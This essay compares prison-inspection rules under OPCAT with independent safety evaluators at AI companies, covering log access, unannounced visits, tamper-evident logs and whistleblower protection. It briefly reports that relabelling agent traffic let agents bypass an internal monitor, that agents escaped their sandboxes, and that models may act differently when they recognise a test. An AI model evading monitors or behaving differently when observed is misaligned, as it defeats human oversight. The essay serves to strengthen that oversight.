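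Random sampling rarely finds rare events. If only ten logs in the million showed the problem, a draw of 3,000 would have about a 3% chance of including even one. An evaluator therefore also needs to be able to start from an alert, open the logs around it, find out which other agents touched the same system, and then ask for the previous month's logs. Prison inspectors follow leads in much the same way when they see a strange entry in a use-of-force register and go to look at the cell.

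The inventory comes first because both methods need a complete index. A company can't offer a random sample of its agents' work without a full list of its agents.

METR has since described what investigators of such incidents should have. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, its list includes:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- complete transcripts or environments;
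- interviews with staff;
- automated searches of the training data to find out, for example, how often similar things happened during training.

For more thorough work, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. OPCAT has no equivalent of these experiments or of rerunning the model. An evaluator with the right access could recreate the conditions of an incident and watch it happen again, which no prison inspector can do.

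### Employee-like and scoped access

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR's team broad access, letting it see roughly what the company's own risk staff see. OpenAI instead started with a question for each assessor and supplied what it thought the question required.

Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. Its earlier practice shows how wide that gap could be. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal risk report, under terms agreed before the new arrangement. That is close to inspecting a prison by reading the governor's unpublished annual report. Even so, examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the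 public evidence suggested.

Access removes the worry that the company is withholding a clear answer, but sometimes nobody has one. METR's first assessment under the broader terms was on how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, and METR reported that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what the evidence showed overall.

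"Employee-like" is also a slightly odd measure of access, because it depends on what the company lets certain staff see. Under OPCAT, visitors may see the whole prison, including areas that most officers never enter. If Anthropic keeps a project from its own risk team, METR would presumably not see it either. A stricter clause would give evaluators a list of all projects and require the company to explain any it withheld. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what information embedded evaluators should have.

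At OpenAI, assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in the company's words, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. The full menu is impressive. It includes checkpoints, source code, the data OpenAI uses to train and test its models, its monitoring systems and technical documents, and conversations with the staff who did the work. But each assessor gets only a part of it:

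- Apollo Research's first stage covers selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, test results, records of training interventions, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged.
- METR may sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind. Within that run and the agreed terms, METR would set its own priorities.
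- Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read their raw chains of thought, meaning the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also gets selected internal tests, a large number of past transcripts and some of OpenAI's safety documentation.

METR's terms come closest to a free choice of sample, but only within one area. They are like letting prison inspectors go anywhere they want on one wing, which is better than a guided tour of the whole prison but doesn't show them what is happening on the other wings.

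The word "selected" matters a great deal in the other two agreements. One claim Apollo is supposed to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear log of an attempt would refute this, but supporting it requires either all the logs or a sample that Apollo has drawn from all of them, because if anyone else chooses the logs, the rest might still show subversion. If Apollo finds nothing in the records it receives, it will have shown only that those records contain nothing it could recognise as subversion.

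EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it if they did. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

Transluce's agreement is the most explicit about what happens when an assessor wants to see more: Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The published terms don't list any grounds for refusal, whereas Article 14 of OPCAT lists four, all of them temporary. An AI company could have a good reason to delay access. For example, if it is trying to expel an intruder from its network, it may not want outsiders opening new accounts on the affected systems. A clause modelled on OPCAT would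 list that emergency as a ground for delay and allow the delay only while the emergency lasts.

Transluce instead has the right to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This resembles what the SPT did in Australia and has the same strengths and weaknesses. Readers will at least learn what access OpenAI refused, but a company that doesn't mind the embarrassment can keep refusing.

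### What the access is enough to conclude

GovAI treats scope and information gathering as separate design questions, and an evaluator can indeed have a broad remit but poor records, or excellent records on a narrow subject. On scope, the paper recommends that companies begin hosting embedded assessments now, and that these cover at least three areas: how companies monitor their internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned.

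OpenAI's first round covers these three areas unevenly. Apollo, METR and Transluce are all working on alignment in some form. Part of Apollo's work covers monitoring, and METR's second assessment would add to that if it goes ahead. None of the announced assignments focuses mainly on agents' permissions and security controls, which is a strange gap four months after agents got out of their sandboxes. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is broad enough to include all three areas, but its first published assessment under those terms was about something else.

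Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a given amount of access justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment. At the highest level, they could rule out material deception by the company.

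In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. It set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 would require more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a more complete view of risk across the company. Transluce's six weeks look like a form of AAL-1. METR's position at Anthropic is probably nearer to AAL-2, at least in what its team can see.

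Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, rather than check an approach the company has preselected, and to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If an evaluator approves a model's permissions in March and the company connects it to a new system in April, the approval should expire. Prison reports have no such mechanism and would benefit less from one, because what a prison can do doesn't usually change between visits.

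Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Prison visitors get a small part of that assurance from the building. They can walk the corridors, count the cells and notice a locked door that is missing from the plan. An evaluator sees a company's models only through the company's own software, and an incomplete log index can look the same as a complete one. Evaluators could compare the company's inventory of models with records of how it allocates its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues include among the information auditors should receive. If the listed models account for 80% of the computing power in use, the evaluators would know to ask about the other 20%.

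## Does it matter that visits are unannounced?

Visitors who can enter a site and read its records still can't tell whether it looked the same a week earlier. The traditional remedy is to visit unannounced, so that the institution can't prepare. Experiments in hospitals and nursing homes support this remedy less than one might expect. Unannounced visits may also be easier to replace at an AI company, because its systems can record what its models do whether or not anyone is visiting.

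### Who gets notice

The word "unannounced" does not appear in OPCAT. In *Establishment and Designation of National Preventive Mechanisms* (2006), the Association for the Prevention of Torture infers that national preventive mechanisms may visit unannounced, at any time of day or night, because the treaty gives no ground for refusing them entry.

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture reads the treaty in a similar way. Its *Analytical assessment tool for national preventive mechanisms* (NPMs) says that NPM visits "may be unannounced". It advises states to give the NPM the legal power to decide when to visit and whether to announce it. This is guidance, not treaty text, but some states had already legislated along these lines. The Czech Republic, for example, amended its law before ratifying in 2006 so that its ombudsman could enter "without prior warning".

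International bodies have to tell a state that they plan to visit. Article 13 of OPCAT requires this of the SPT so that the state can make practical arrangements, and the European convention requires similar notice from the CPT. Neither body has to name the prisons it will visit, so a government might know that a delegation is coming in May while the governor of a particular prison finds out only when it arrives. National inspectorates can arrive without notice, as England's usually does.

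APT thinks some visits can be announced. It says notice often makes long, in-depth visits more productive, but short unannounced visits are the only sure way to see daily life. Its main worry about notice is that staff will conceal things. The UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, an independent expert who also visits prisons, warned in 2005 that staff with advance notice might hide conditions, or move or threaten detainees. He reported that this had happened even when staff delayed him at the entrance for as little as 30 minutes.

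### Experiments with notice

The best direct test took place in Denmark, where the national accreditation institute had always announced its hospital inspections. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to an unannounced inspection and 11 to an announced one. Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, and assumed that the inspection would take place over the two days before the meeting. The inspectors came on those days for the announced group, but about three months earlier for the unannounced group.

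The inspectors worked in pairs, a doctor and a nurse, and checked 113 indicators in each department they chose. This produced 16,202 usable ratings. Hospitals in the unannounced group fell short on 4.0% of their ratings, compared with 3.5% in the announced group. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.54).

Ehlers and colleagues had expected unannounced inspections to double the failure rate, from 5% to 10%. Their result makes a gap of that size very unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval extends to 2.5 percentage points more failures under unannounced inspection, which would be a large increase from a base of 3.5%.

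The hospitals also had little to gain from preparing. The organisers had agreed not to make the results public or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date may not have bothered. The trial is therefore good evidence that notice makes little difference when the results have no consequences, but weak evidence about institutions with something to hide. It also couldn't measure deterrence, because none of the hospitals had been operating with the knowledge that inspectors could arrive on any day.

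In a Dutch study, *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013) found only three relevant articles in the literature. They then compared inspections of the same nursing homes, first without notice and later with it. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave a better picture of the care that residents received. Announced visits worked better for assessing the organisation behind that care. Homes had time to fix whatever the first visit revealed before the second, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

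An Australian trial, reviewed in *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), points in a similar direction. It gave 20 healthcare organisations and 7 general practices two days' notice instead of the usual four months or a year. Their ratings were similar overall to those from their previous inspections, but more of them fell below the accreditation threshold, mostly because of clinical standards. The trial is weaker evidence than the Danish one because it was not randomised and the organisations may have chosen to take part. Australia has since made short-notice assessment compulsory for all hospitals, according to a research protocol, *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*.

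One explanation for the Dutch and Australian results is that notice affects what staff do more than what managers have on file. A complaints procedure remains after the inspectors leave, whereas nurses can follow the hand-washing rules carefully for two days and then relax. Even an unannounced visit may not be a surprise, because somebody can always tip off the institution, as Hinchcliff and colleagues note.

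### The effect of being watched

Even when a visit is unannounced, staff know they are being inspected once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has inspected them without notice since 2006. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) tested whether patients fared better during the Commission's visits to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compared Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it.

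Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for patients' characteristics reduced the difference to 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted difference was larger, at 0.38 points. The researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes.

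The researchers don't know what caused the drop. Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual and kept them for about as long, and secondary measures, such as one type of hospital infection, did not change significantly. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer ahead.

Barnett and colleagues' study suggests that inspectors see slightly better than ordinary practice, even when they arrive unannounced. If careful people become more careful under observation, people who are mistreating someone can presumably stop for a few days. The study provides no evidence that hospitals were hiding anything, and it can't show that unannounced inspections work better than announced ones, because it had no announced inspections to compare.

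US immigration detention is closer to prison than any of the settings in these studies. *ICE's Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities* (2018), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, reports that two teams inspected the more than 200 facilities where Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds migrants, and that they always gave notice. ICE field staff said the notice let managers temporarily change their practices to pass. That is the opinion of people well placed to know, but nobody measured the effect.

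The review is more informative about thoroughness. In the 2016 fiscal year, ICE's Office of Detention Oversight and a private contractor, the Nakamoto Group, inspected the same 29 facilities, both giving notice each time. The Office found 475 deficiencies, while Nakamoto found 209, even though it checked more than twice as many standards.

DHS OIG watched both teams at work. One of the contractor's inspectors recorded, without opening detainees' files, that they held the required identity documents. Another wrote on the second day of an inspection that the inspector general's hotline could be reached from several units, though a fault blocked all toll-free calls until the third day. Arriving unannounced would not have helped inspectors who worked like this.

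None of these studies tested unannounced visits to an institution that was hiding abuse and would suffer if visitors found it. For such places, the case for surprise rests on what visitors have seen themselves, such as the disused areas that English young offender institutions opened when senior leaders visited. That seems enough reason to keep prison visits unannounced. Whether visits to an AI company should also be unannounced depends on what the company could hide between receiving notice and the visit.

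### What an AI company could change in an hour

GovAI discusses random spot checks, in which the company knows the agreed period when evaluators may come but not the day. Unannounced inspections are already standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene. GovAI warns that an AI company might have to vet the visitors, give them devices, find staff to talk to them and perhaps pause a large training run, all at short notice. It also thinks surprise may add little when the evidence is hard to manipulate in advance.

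With an hour's warning, a team could shut down an agent that was running without approval, reduce other agents' permissions, or switch on a monitor that engineers had muted because of false alarms. It could also move an awkward discussion from a messaging channel to a phone call. It could not retrain a model in that time, and it would struggle to rewrite a month of agent logs consistently across several systems. With three weeks' warning, it could also choose which documents to present and coach the staff who would be interviewed.

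Many of these last-minute changes would leave traces if the company keeps a history of its settings. Unlike repainting a cell, which hides its earlier state, changing an agent's permissions can create an entry showing who made the change and when. If evaluators arrive at 11:00 and find that somebody tightened the permissions of forty agents at 10:15, they learn what the permissions were before and that somebody thought they needed changing.

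The phone call leaves no such trace. GovAI warns that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluators can't see. Surprise visits and logs would do little to prevent this, and they wouldn't stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test.

### Four visits and a two-week lapse

A simple calculation shows how much logs can add. Suppose that a company's monitoring of its agents fails once in a year, for 14 days in a row, and that evaluators visit on four days that year. They pick each day independently at random, and they always notice the lapse if they are there while it is happening. The chance that at least one visit falls within the lapse is

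1 − (351/365)⁴ ≈ 14.5%.

Four evenly spaced visits would have a 15.3% chance (4 × 14/365) of catching a bad practice that lasts 14 days, and choosing random dates doesn't improve the odds. Random dates only stop the company from suspending the practice on the day of the visit. A 50% chance would take 18 random visits a year, and a 90% chance would take 59. The volunteers who monitor English prisons can visit that often because there are so many of them.

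Now suppose the evaluators visit four times, about 91 days apart, and read all the logs the company has kept.

| Arrangement | Share of the year evaluators can observe or read about | Chance of covering at least one day of the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Four random visits, no logs | 1% | 14.5% |
| Four evenly spaced visits, logs kept 30 days | 33% | 47% |
| Four evenly spaced visits, logs kept 90 days | 99% | 100% |

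If the company keeps logs for 90 days, the gap between one visit's records and the next is only about a day, too short to contain a two-week lapse. Knowing all four dates years in advance would make no difference, as long as the company couldn't alter the logs. It therefore needs to keep logs for roughly the longest interval between visits, and keeping them slightly longer would leave some margin for a postponed visit.

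The Hugging Face break-in shows why the retention period matters. OpenAI planned the investigators' first visit for the end of July. If it had kept its logs for only 30 days, the records of the first sighting in late May and the June 27 security flag would have been gone by then, while a 90-day period would have preserved both. There is no sign that OpenAI deletes logs that quickly, but an evaluator's access to them shouldn't depend on a company choosing to keep them.

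The calculation assumes that the company keeps every log for the full period and that evaluators recognise the lapse when they read about it. The second assumption is optimistic, since there may be a million logs a month. Above all, the calculation assumes the lapse leaves a record, which it may not.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. According to GovAI, METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. An evaluator who only read the monitoring records could have missed an agent that had done this. METR found the flaw by testing the system, but a separate record, such as one of network traffic or computing use, might also have exposed it by showing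 more agent activity than the monitors had counted.

### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

Logs can replace unannounced visits only if the company can't revise them before the evaluators arrive. One standard technique is to write the logs to storage where no one, not even an administrator, can change or delete an entry until a set date.

The company can also compute a short digital fingerprint, known as a hash, from each day's logs combined with the previous day's fingerprint. Changing an entry from March would then change every fingerprint from that day on. The evaluators collect the latest fingerprint each day and store it outside the company. When they visit, they recompute the chain from the logs and check that it matches the fingerprints they stored. The company can share the fingerprints without revealing what is in the logs.

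A matching chain shows that nobody has altered the logs since the company computed the fingerprints, but not that the logs were complete or accurate to begin with. A bound prison register with numbered pages has the same limitation, because a missing page is obvious but an officer can still fail to write something down. Prisons deal with this partly by comparing one record with another. At Belmarsh, camera footage exposed the missed suicide-watch observations, which was possible only because the prison still had the footage.

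A clause on log retention could set a minimum period and prevent the teams under review from deleting their own logs. It could also suspend all deletion as soon as the company opens an incident, and require the company to record any time that logging stops, since inspectors may treat a gap as a finding. Storing the logs would cost money, and agent logs can contain personal information about staff. Still, these rules would be much less disruptive than stopping a training run for an unannounced inspection.

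### Evaluators who are already inside

GovAI would prefer evaluators to be present continuously, and treats periodic visits as a stopgap. US regulators already do this in some industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the main federal bank supervisor keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who stay can notice changes as they happen and check whether earlier fixes still work, without needing a new agreement each time something goes wrong.

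A resident team also avoids much of the practical difficulty of surprise inspections. It has already been vetted and has its laptops, so it can open a log at any time without warning anyone. METR's team at Anthropic is in roughly this position. OpenAI's assessors on fixed terms are closer to announced inspectors, because the company knows when they will start.

However, the evaluators work on the company's equipment, and the security measures that GovAI suggests include logging their activity. Logging is a sensible protection against theft or misuse, but it also means that someone at the company could see which files an evaluator is reading and warn the team concerned. The company could limit this risk by letting only a small security group, separate from the teams under review, see the logs.

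ICE's experience with on-site monitors suggests that a permanent presence can find many problems. In December 2017, ICE had 35 monitors covering 54 facilities. In fiscal year 2017, the monitors noted 6,216 deficiencies and resolved 4,331, according to DHS OIG. They depended on local ICE managers for many of the corrections, and one supervisor said that some of those managers considered them "a nuisance".

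The effect of a permanent presence on ordinary behaviour is less clear. In the US hospitals, the drop in deaths disappeared once the inspectors had gone. If they had stayed, the drop might have lasted, which would be an excellent reason to keep them there. Staff might equally have got used to them and gone back to their old habits. GovAI also worries that evaluators who stay a long time may lose some independence, and suggests that colleagues who don't work at the company review their findings.

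Those colleagues could also make occasional unannounced visits. They would best spend them checking things that logs record badly, for example by asking an engineer to show them which agents are running at that moment and who is watching the alerts.

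## How do visitors hear from insiders, and who protects those who talk?

Some of what happens in an institution is never recorded, and visitors learn of it only if insiders tell them. OPCAT therefore gives visitors the right to interview people in private and forbids the authorities to punish anyone for talking to them. Employees of an AI company have no equivalent protection when they talk to a private evaluator.

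### Interviews that staff can't overhear

Under OPCAT, visitors interview people "without witnesses", apart from a translator if the visitors need one. The visitors choose whom to interview, and besides detainees they might pick a nurse, a cook or a former prisoner. If the prison governor chose, he could send only contented prisoners and would have little need to listen in.

Letting inspectors choose whom they interview also protects the people who talk. If inspectors interview one prisoner on a wing and ask the governor about beatings in the shower room the next morning, every officer will know who told them. If they interview thirty, some of them picked at random, officers will find it much harder to guess who did.

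England's prison inspectorate also gives a confidential questionnaire to a random sample of prisoners at each full inspection. A survey reaches people who would never ask to see an inspector, and it can show that a problem is common without exposing anyone who mentioned it. It is less good at explaining the problem, so if 40% of prisoners say they feel unsafe, the inspectors still have to find out where and why.

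Inspectors then compare what people tell them with what they see and read. If a prisoner says he spends 23 hours a day in his cell, they can check the unlock records, ask his neighbours and observe the landing themselves. His claim may be true even if the records don't support it, because the officers he is complaining about may have written them.

### "Whether true or false"

Article 15 of OPCAT protects people who talk to the SPT, and Article 21 protects those who talk to national bodies. Under both, no authority or official may "order, apply, permit or tolerate" a sanction against any person or organisation for giving visitors information. The words "permit or tolerate" cover an officer who looks away while other prisoners beat up an informer. The articles also forbid harming the person in any other way, which would cover taking away a prisoner's kitchen job or moving him far from his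 family.

The protection applies to any information, "whether true or false", so it even covers a prisoner who lies about an officer. If it covered only true statements, the institution, which holds most of the evidence, could declare a statement false and punish the person who made it. A prisoner who had seen only part of an incident would also have good reason to keep quiet. Visitors make recommendations and don't convict anyone, so a lie that they check and reject mostly wastes their time, although it can be unpleasant for the officer.

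OPCAT also forbids both international and national visitors to publish personal data without the express consent of the person concerned, and Article 21 makes confidential information that a national body collects "privileged". Leaving out a name may not be enough to protect someone, since a report that quotes "a pregnant woman on the night medication list" has probably identified her to every officer on the wing.

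The treaty is weaker on what happens after a reprisal. The SPT can propose a short follow-up visit, recommend that the state investigate, and ask the Committee against Torture for a public statement if the state does nothing to improve the situation. A breach of Article 15 is not itself one of the listed grounds for a statement. Domestic visitors have the advantage of being nearby. A volunteer on an English monitoring board can visit a prisoner a day or two after he talked and see whether he is still in the same cell.

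The SPT can also stop a visit before more people put themselves at risk. It suspended a visit to Rwanda in October 2017 and cancelled the rest of it the following year. It said that the authorities had obstructed its access to some places and the confidentiality of some interviews, and that it feared reprisals against people it had interviewed. Stopping may have spared some prisoners, but it also meant that the SPT heard from nobody else during that visit.

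### What OpenAI's staff can tell Apollo

The human insiders at an AI company are its employees. Whether a model's own statements could count as testimony is a separate question. Before the Hugging Face break-in, some OpenAI employees knew about a problem that outsiders didn't. In an October 29 letter to OpenAI, twenty House Democrats wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, which cites the *New York Times*, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers without mentioning these warnings.

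An evaluator who interviewed the testing staff in private that spring might well have heard about them. OpenAI currently offers its assessors discussions with "the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", as quoted by Mowshowitz. This wording leaves open who picks the researchers and whether a manager can sit in.

Apollo Research's agreement bars it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

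Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was delaying a training run. Apollo can publish this if it finds the change in the settings history, or if OpenAI confirms it. Otherwise it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The term has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or bear grudges. A careful prison inspector wouldn't base a finding on one uncorroborated conversation either. But the inspector decides when there is enough corroboration, and can report that many prisoners made the same allegation even if the governor denies it. It isn't clear from Apollo's summary of the term whether matching accounts of the same weekend, given separately by five engineers, would count as independent proof.

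Asking for an attestation could also expose the source. Apollo would have to describe what it wanted OpenAI to confirm, and if only four people were on duty that weekend, the company would have a short list of suspects. Apollo could hide the source better by asking about every monitor outage that month, or by finding the log entry itself instead of asking.

Finding the log entry depends on access, which is now in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained in December that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reported. OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If Meinke is right, Apollo will have fewer records to check employees' accounts against, and will more often need OpenAI's attestation.

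The right to disclose a refusal is still worth having. Apollo Research counts it among its "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers may struggle to interpret a refusal, though, because OpenAI might decline if the claim is false, if it is true but embarrassing, or if its lawyers object to attestations in general. It would help if Apollo also published how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused.

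A survey could get round part of the problem, if the company agreed that evaluators could publish the totals. One old technique, randomised response, protects employees even if somebody at the company sees their answers. The evaluator asks, for example, "Have you seen a colleague bypass a monitor this year?" Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then proves nothing about the person who gave it. If a share *p* of employees have seen a bypass, the expected share of "yes" answers is

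½ + *p*/2.

If 120 of 200 employees (60%) answer "yes", the best estimate of *p* is 20%. The privacy makes the estimate less precise: the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 34%, compared with about 14% to 26% if all 200 had told the truth. The method would be useless for a team of six, but in a whole research division it could show a preventive visitor whether bypassing monitors was rare or routine.

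### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety staff, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

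A week later the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they ever knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts, in the letter and on social media, are quite different from each other:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
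- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she reported this to the executive within minutes.

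OpenAI denies retaliating. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. It also said that each of them had violated policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

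More details emerged at the end of October. Constantin reports that OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their encrypted Signal chats with Greenblatt, who investigated the break-in for Redwood Research. The setting alone doesn't show whether they were leaking trade secrets, because a nervous source might also use it. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

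The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. The dismissed researchers had feared that the company would use their case to end its work with METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI named on November 16.

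The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the policies it says the three researchers broke or the evidence that they did, and its critics rely mostly on the researchers' own accounts. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can find a real breach of policy while looking for a reason to dismiss someone.

Uncertainty about what is allowed is discouraging for an employee deciding whether to talk to an evaluator. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he says he lost it because of how he did so. Korbak and colleagues warn that other employees are now afraid to speak, which seems plausible, although nobody has measured it. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In a memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, so both sides seem to agree on this.

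### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

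Within those limits, SB 53 is fairly strong. A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

A private evaluator is not among the protected recipients. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says existing law generally protects California whistleblowers who report internally or to the government or law enforcement, but not those who go to the press or private third parties. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan (2026), who quotes him in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that the three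 dismissed researchers likely wouldn't qualify for protection. Bullock adds that this doesn't make the dismissals right or acceptable.

If an employee sent the same report to a manager and an evaluator, SB 53 might protect the disclosure to the manager, but the company could still claim that it was punishing the employee for the disclosure to the evaluator. The attorney general would be a safer recipient, and he has already issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents.

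The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report breaches through a company's internal channel or to public authorities, but it protects those who go public only in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger. A private conversation with an evaluator doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. But the directive lets a company appoint a third party to run its internal channel. If a company appointed its evaluator, employees who reported breaches to the evaluator would have legal protection.

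These laws suit an employee with something serious to report. Preventive visitors also want to hear about smaller problems, such as engineers muting a noisy monitor on Fridays or nobody reading the weekly alert summary. Such remarks may not describe a breach or a specific danger of catastrophe, so whistleblower law may not protect the person who makes them. OPCAT's rule would protect that person, because it covers any information given to visitors.

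### What to write into a contract, and what to leave to a legislature

An AI company could adopt much of OPCAT's protection tomorrow, but some parts would bind it only if a legislature acted.

| Protection | What a contract could do | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Private interviews | Let evaluators choose the staff, meet them without managers, and keep the conversations off company systems | Give evaluators the same right at companies that haven't invited them |
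| No sanction for talking | Promise this to every employee, whether the information is true or false | Let a public agency investigate and order reinstatement, and make the company prove its reasons |
| Protection of sources | Let evaluators withhold names and notes from the company | Stop a court from ordering evaluators to hand them over |
| Consent to publish personal data | Require the employee's consent, including for details that would identify someone without a name | Penalise anyone who publishes the data, including people who never signed the contract |

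Employees have to be able to enforce the company's promise not to punish them. If the promise appears only in the agreement between the company and the evaluator, a dismissed engineer may have no right to sue under it, and the evaluator may not want to sue its host. The company should put the promise in employees' own contracts or name them as beneficiaries in its agreement with the evaluator. It should also state which channels employees may use, so that it can't later treat a private conversation as evidence of a leak.

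The attestation term would also need to change. Evaluators could publish a finding, alongside the company's denial, once several employees had independently described the same thing. The company could still ask the evaluators to remove real secrets.

A statute would have to define who counts as an evaluator. Bullock's doubts are reasonable if any group could call itself a safety organisation and receive a company's secrets under legal protection. OPCAT avoids that problem because Articles 15 and 21 cover only communications with the SPT and the national bodies that states designate. A similar AI law could name METR and require it to meet security standards. The law would then protect what Korbak told METR during the investigation, if that was why he was dismissed. It wouldn't protect Balesni's talks with other companies, and it would have no bearing on whether Wang should have opened the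 email.

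## What stays confidential, and what is published?

Somebody has to decide how much of what an inspector or evaluator learns on a visit should be public. The CPT and the SPT report to governments in confidence and normally publish only with a government's consent, whereas England's prison inspectorate publishes its findings itself. The AI agreements of autumn 2026 fall somewhere in between. Evaluators can generally publish their conclusions, but the companies can hold back much of the evidence.

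### Secrecy in exchange for access

Article 11 of the European convention makes the CPT's report confidential, along with the information it gathers on a visit and its discussions with the government. The CPT publishes the report, with the government's comments, whenever the government asks it to. If a government refuses to cooperate or to act on the recommendations, Article 10 allows the CPT to make a public statement once it has heard the government's side and two-thirds of its members agree.

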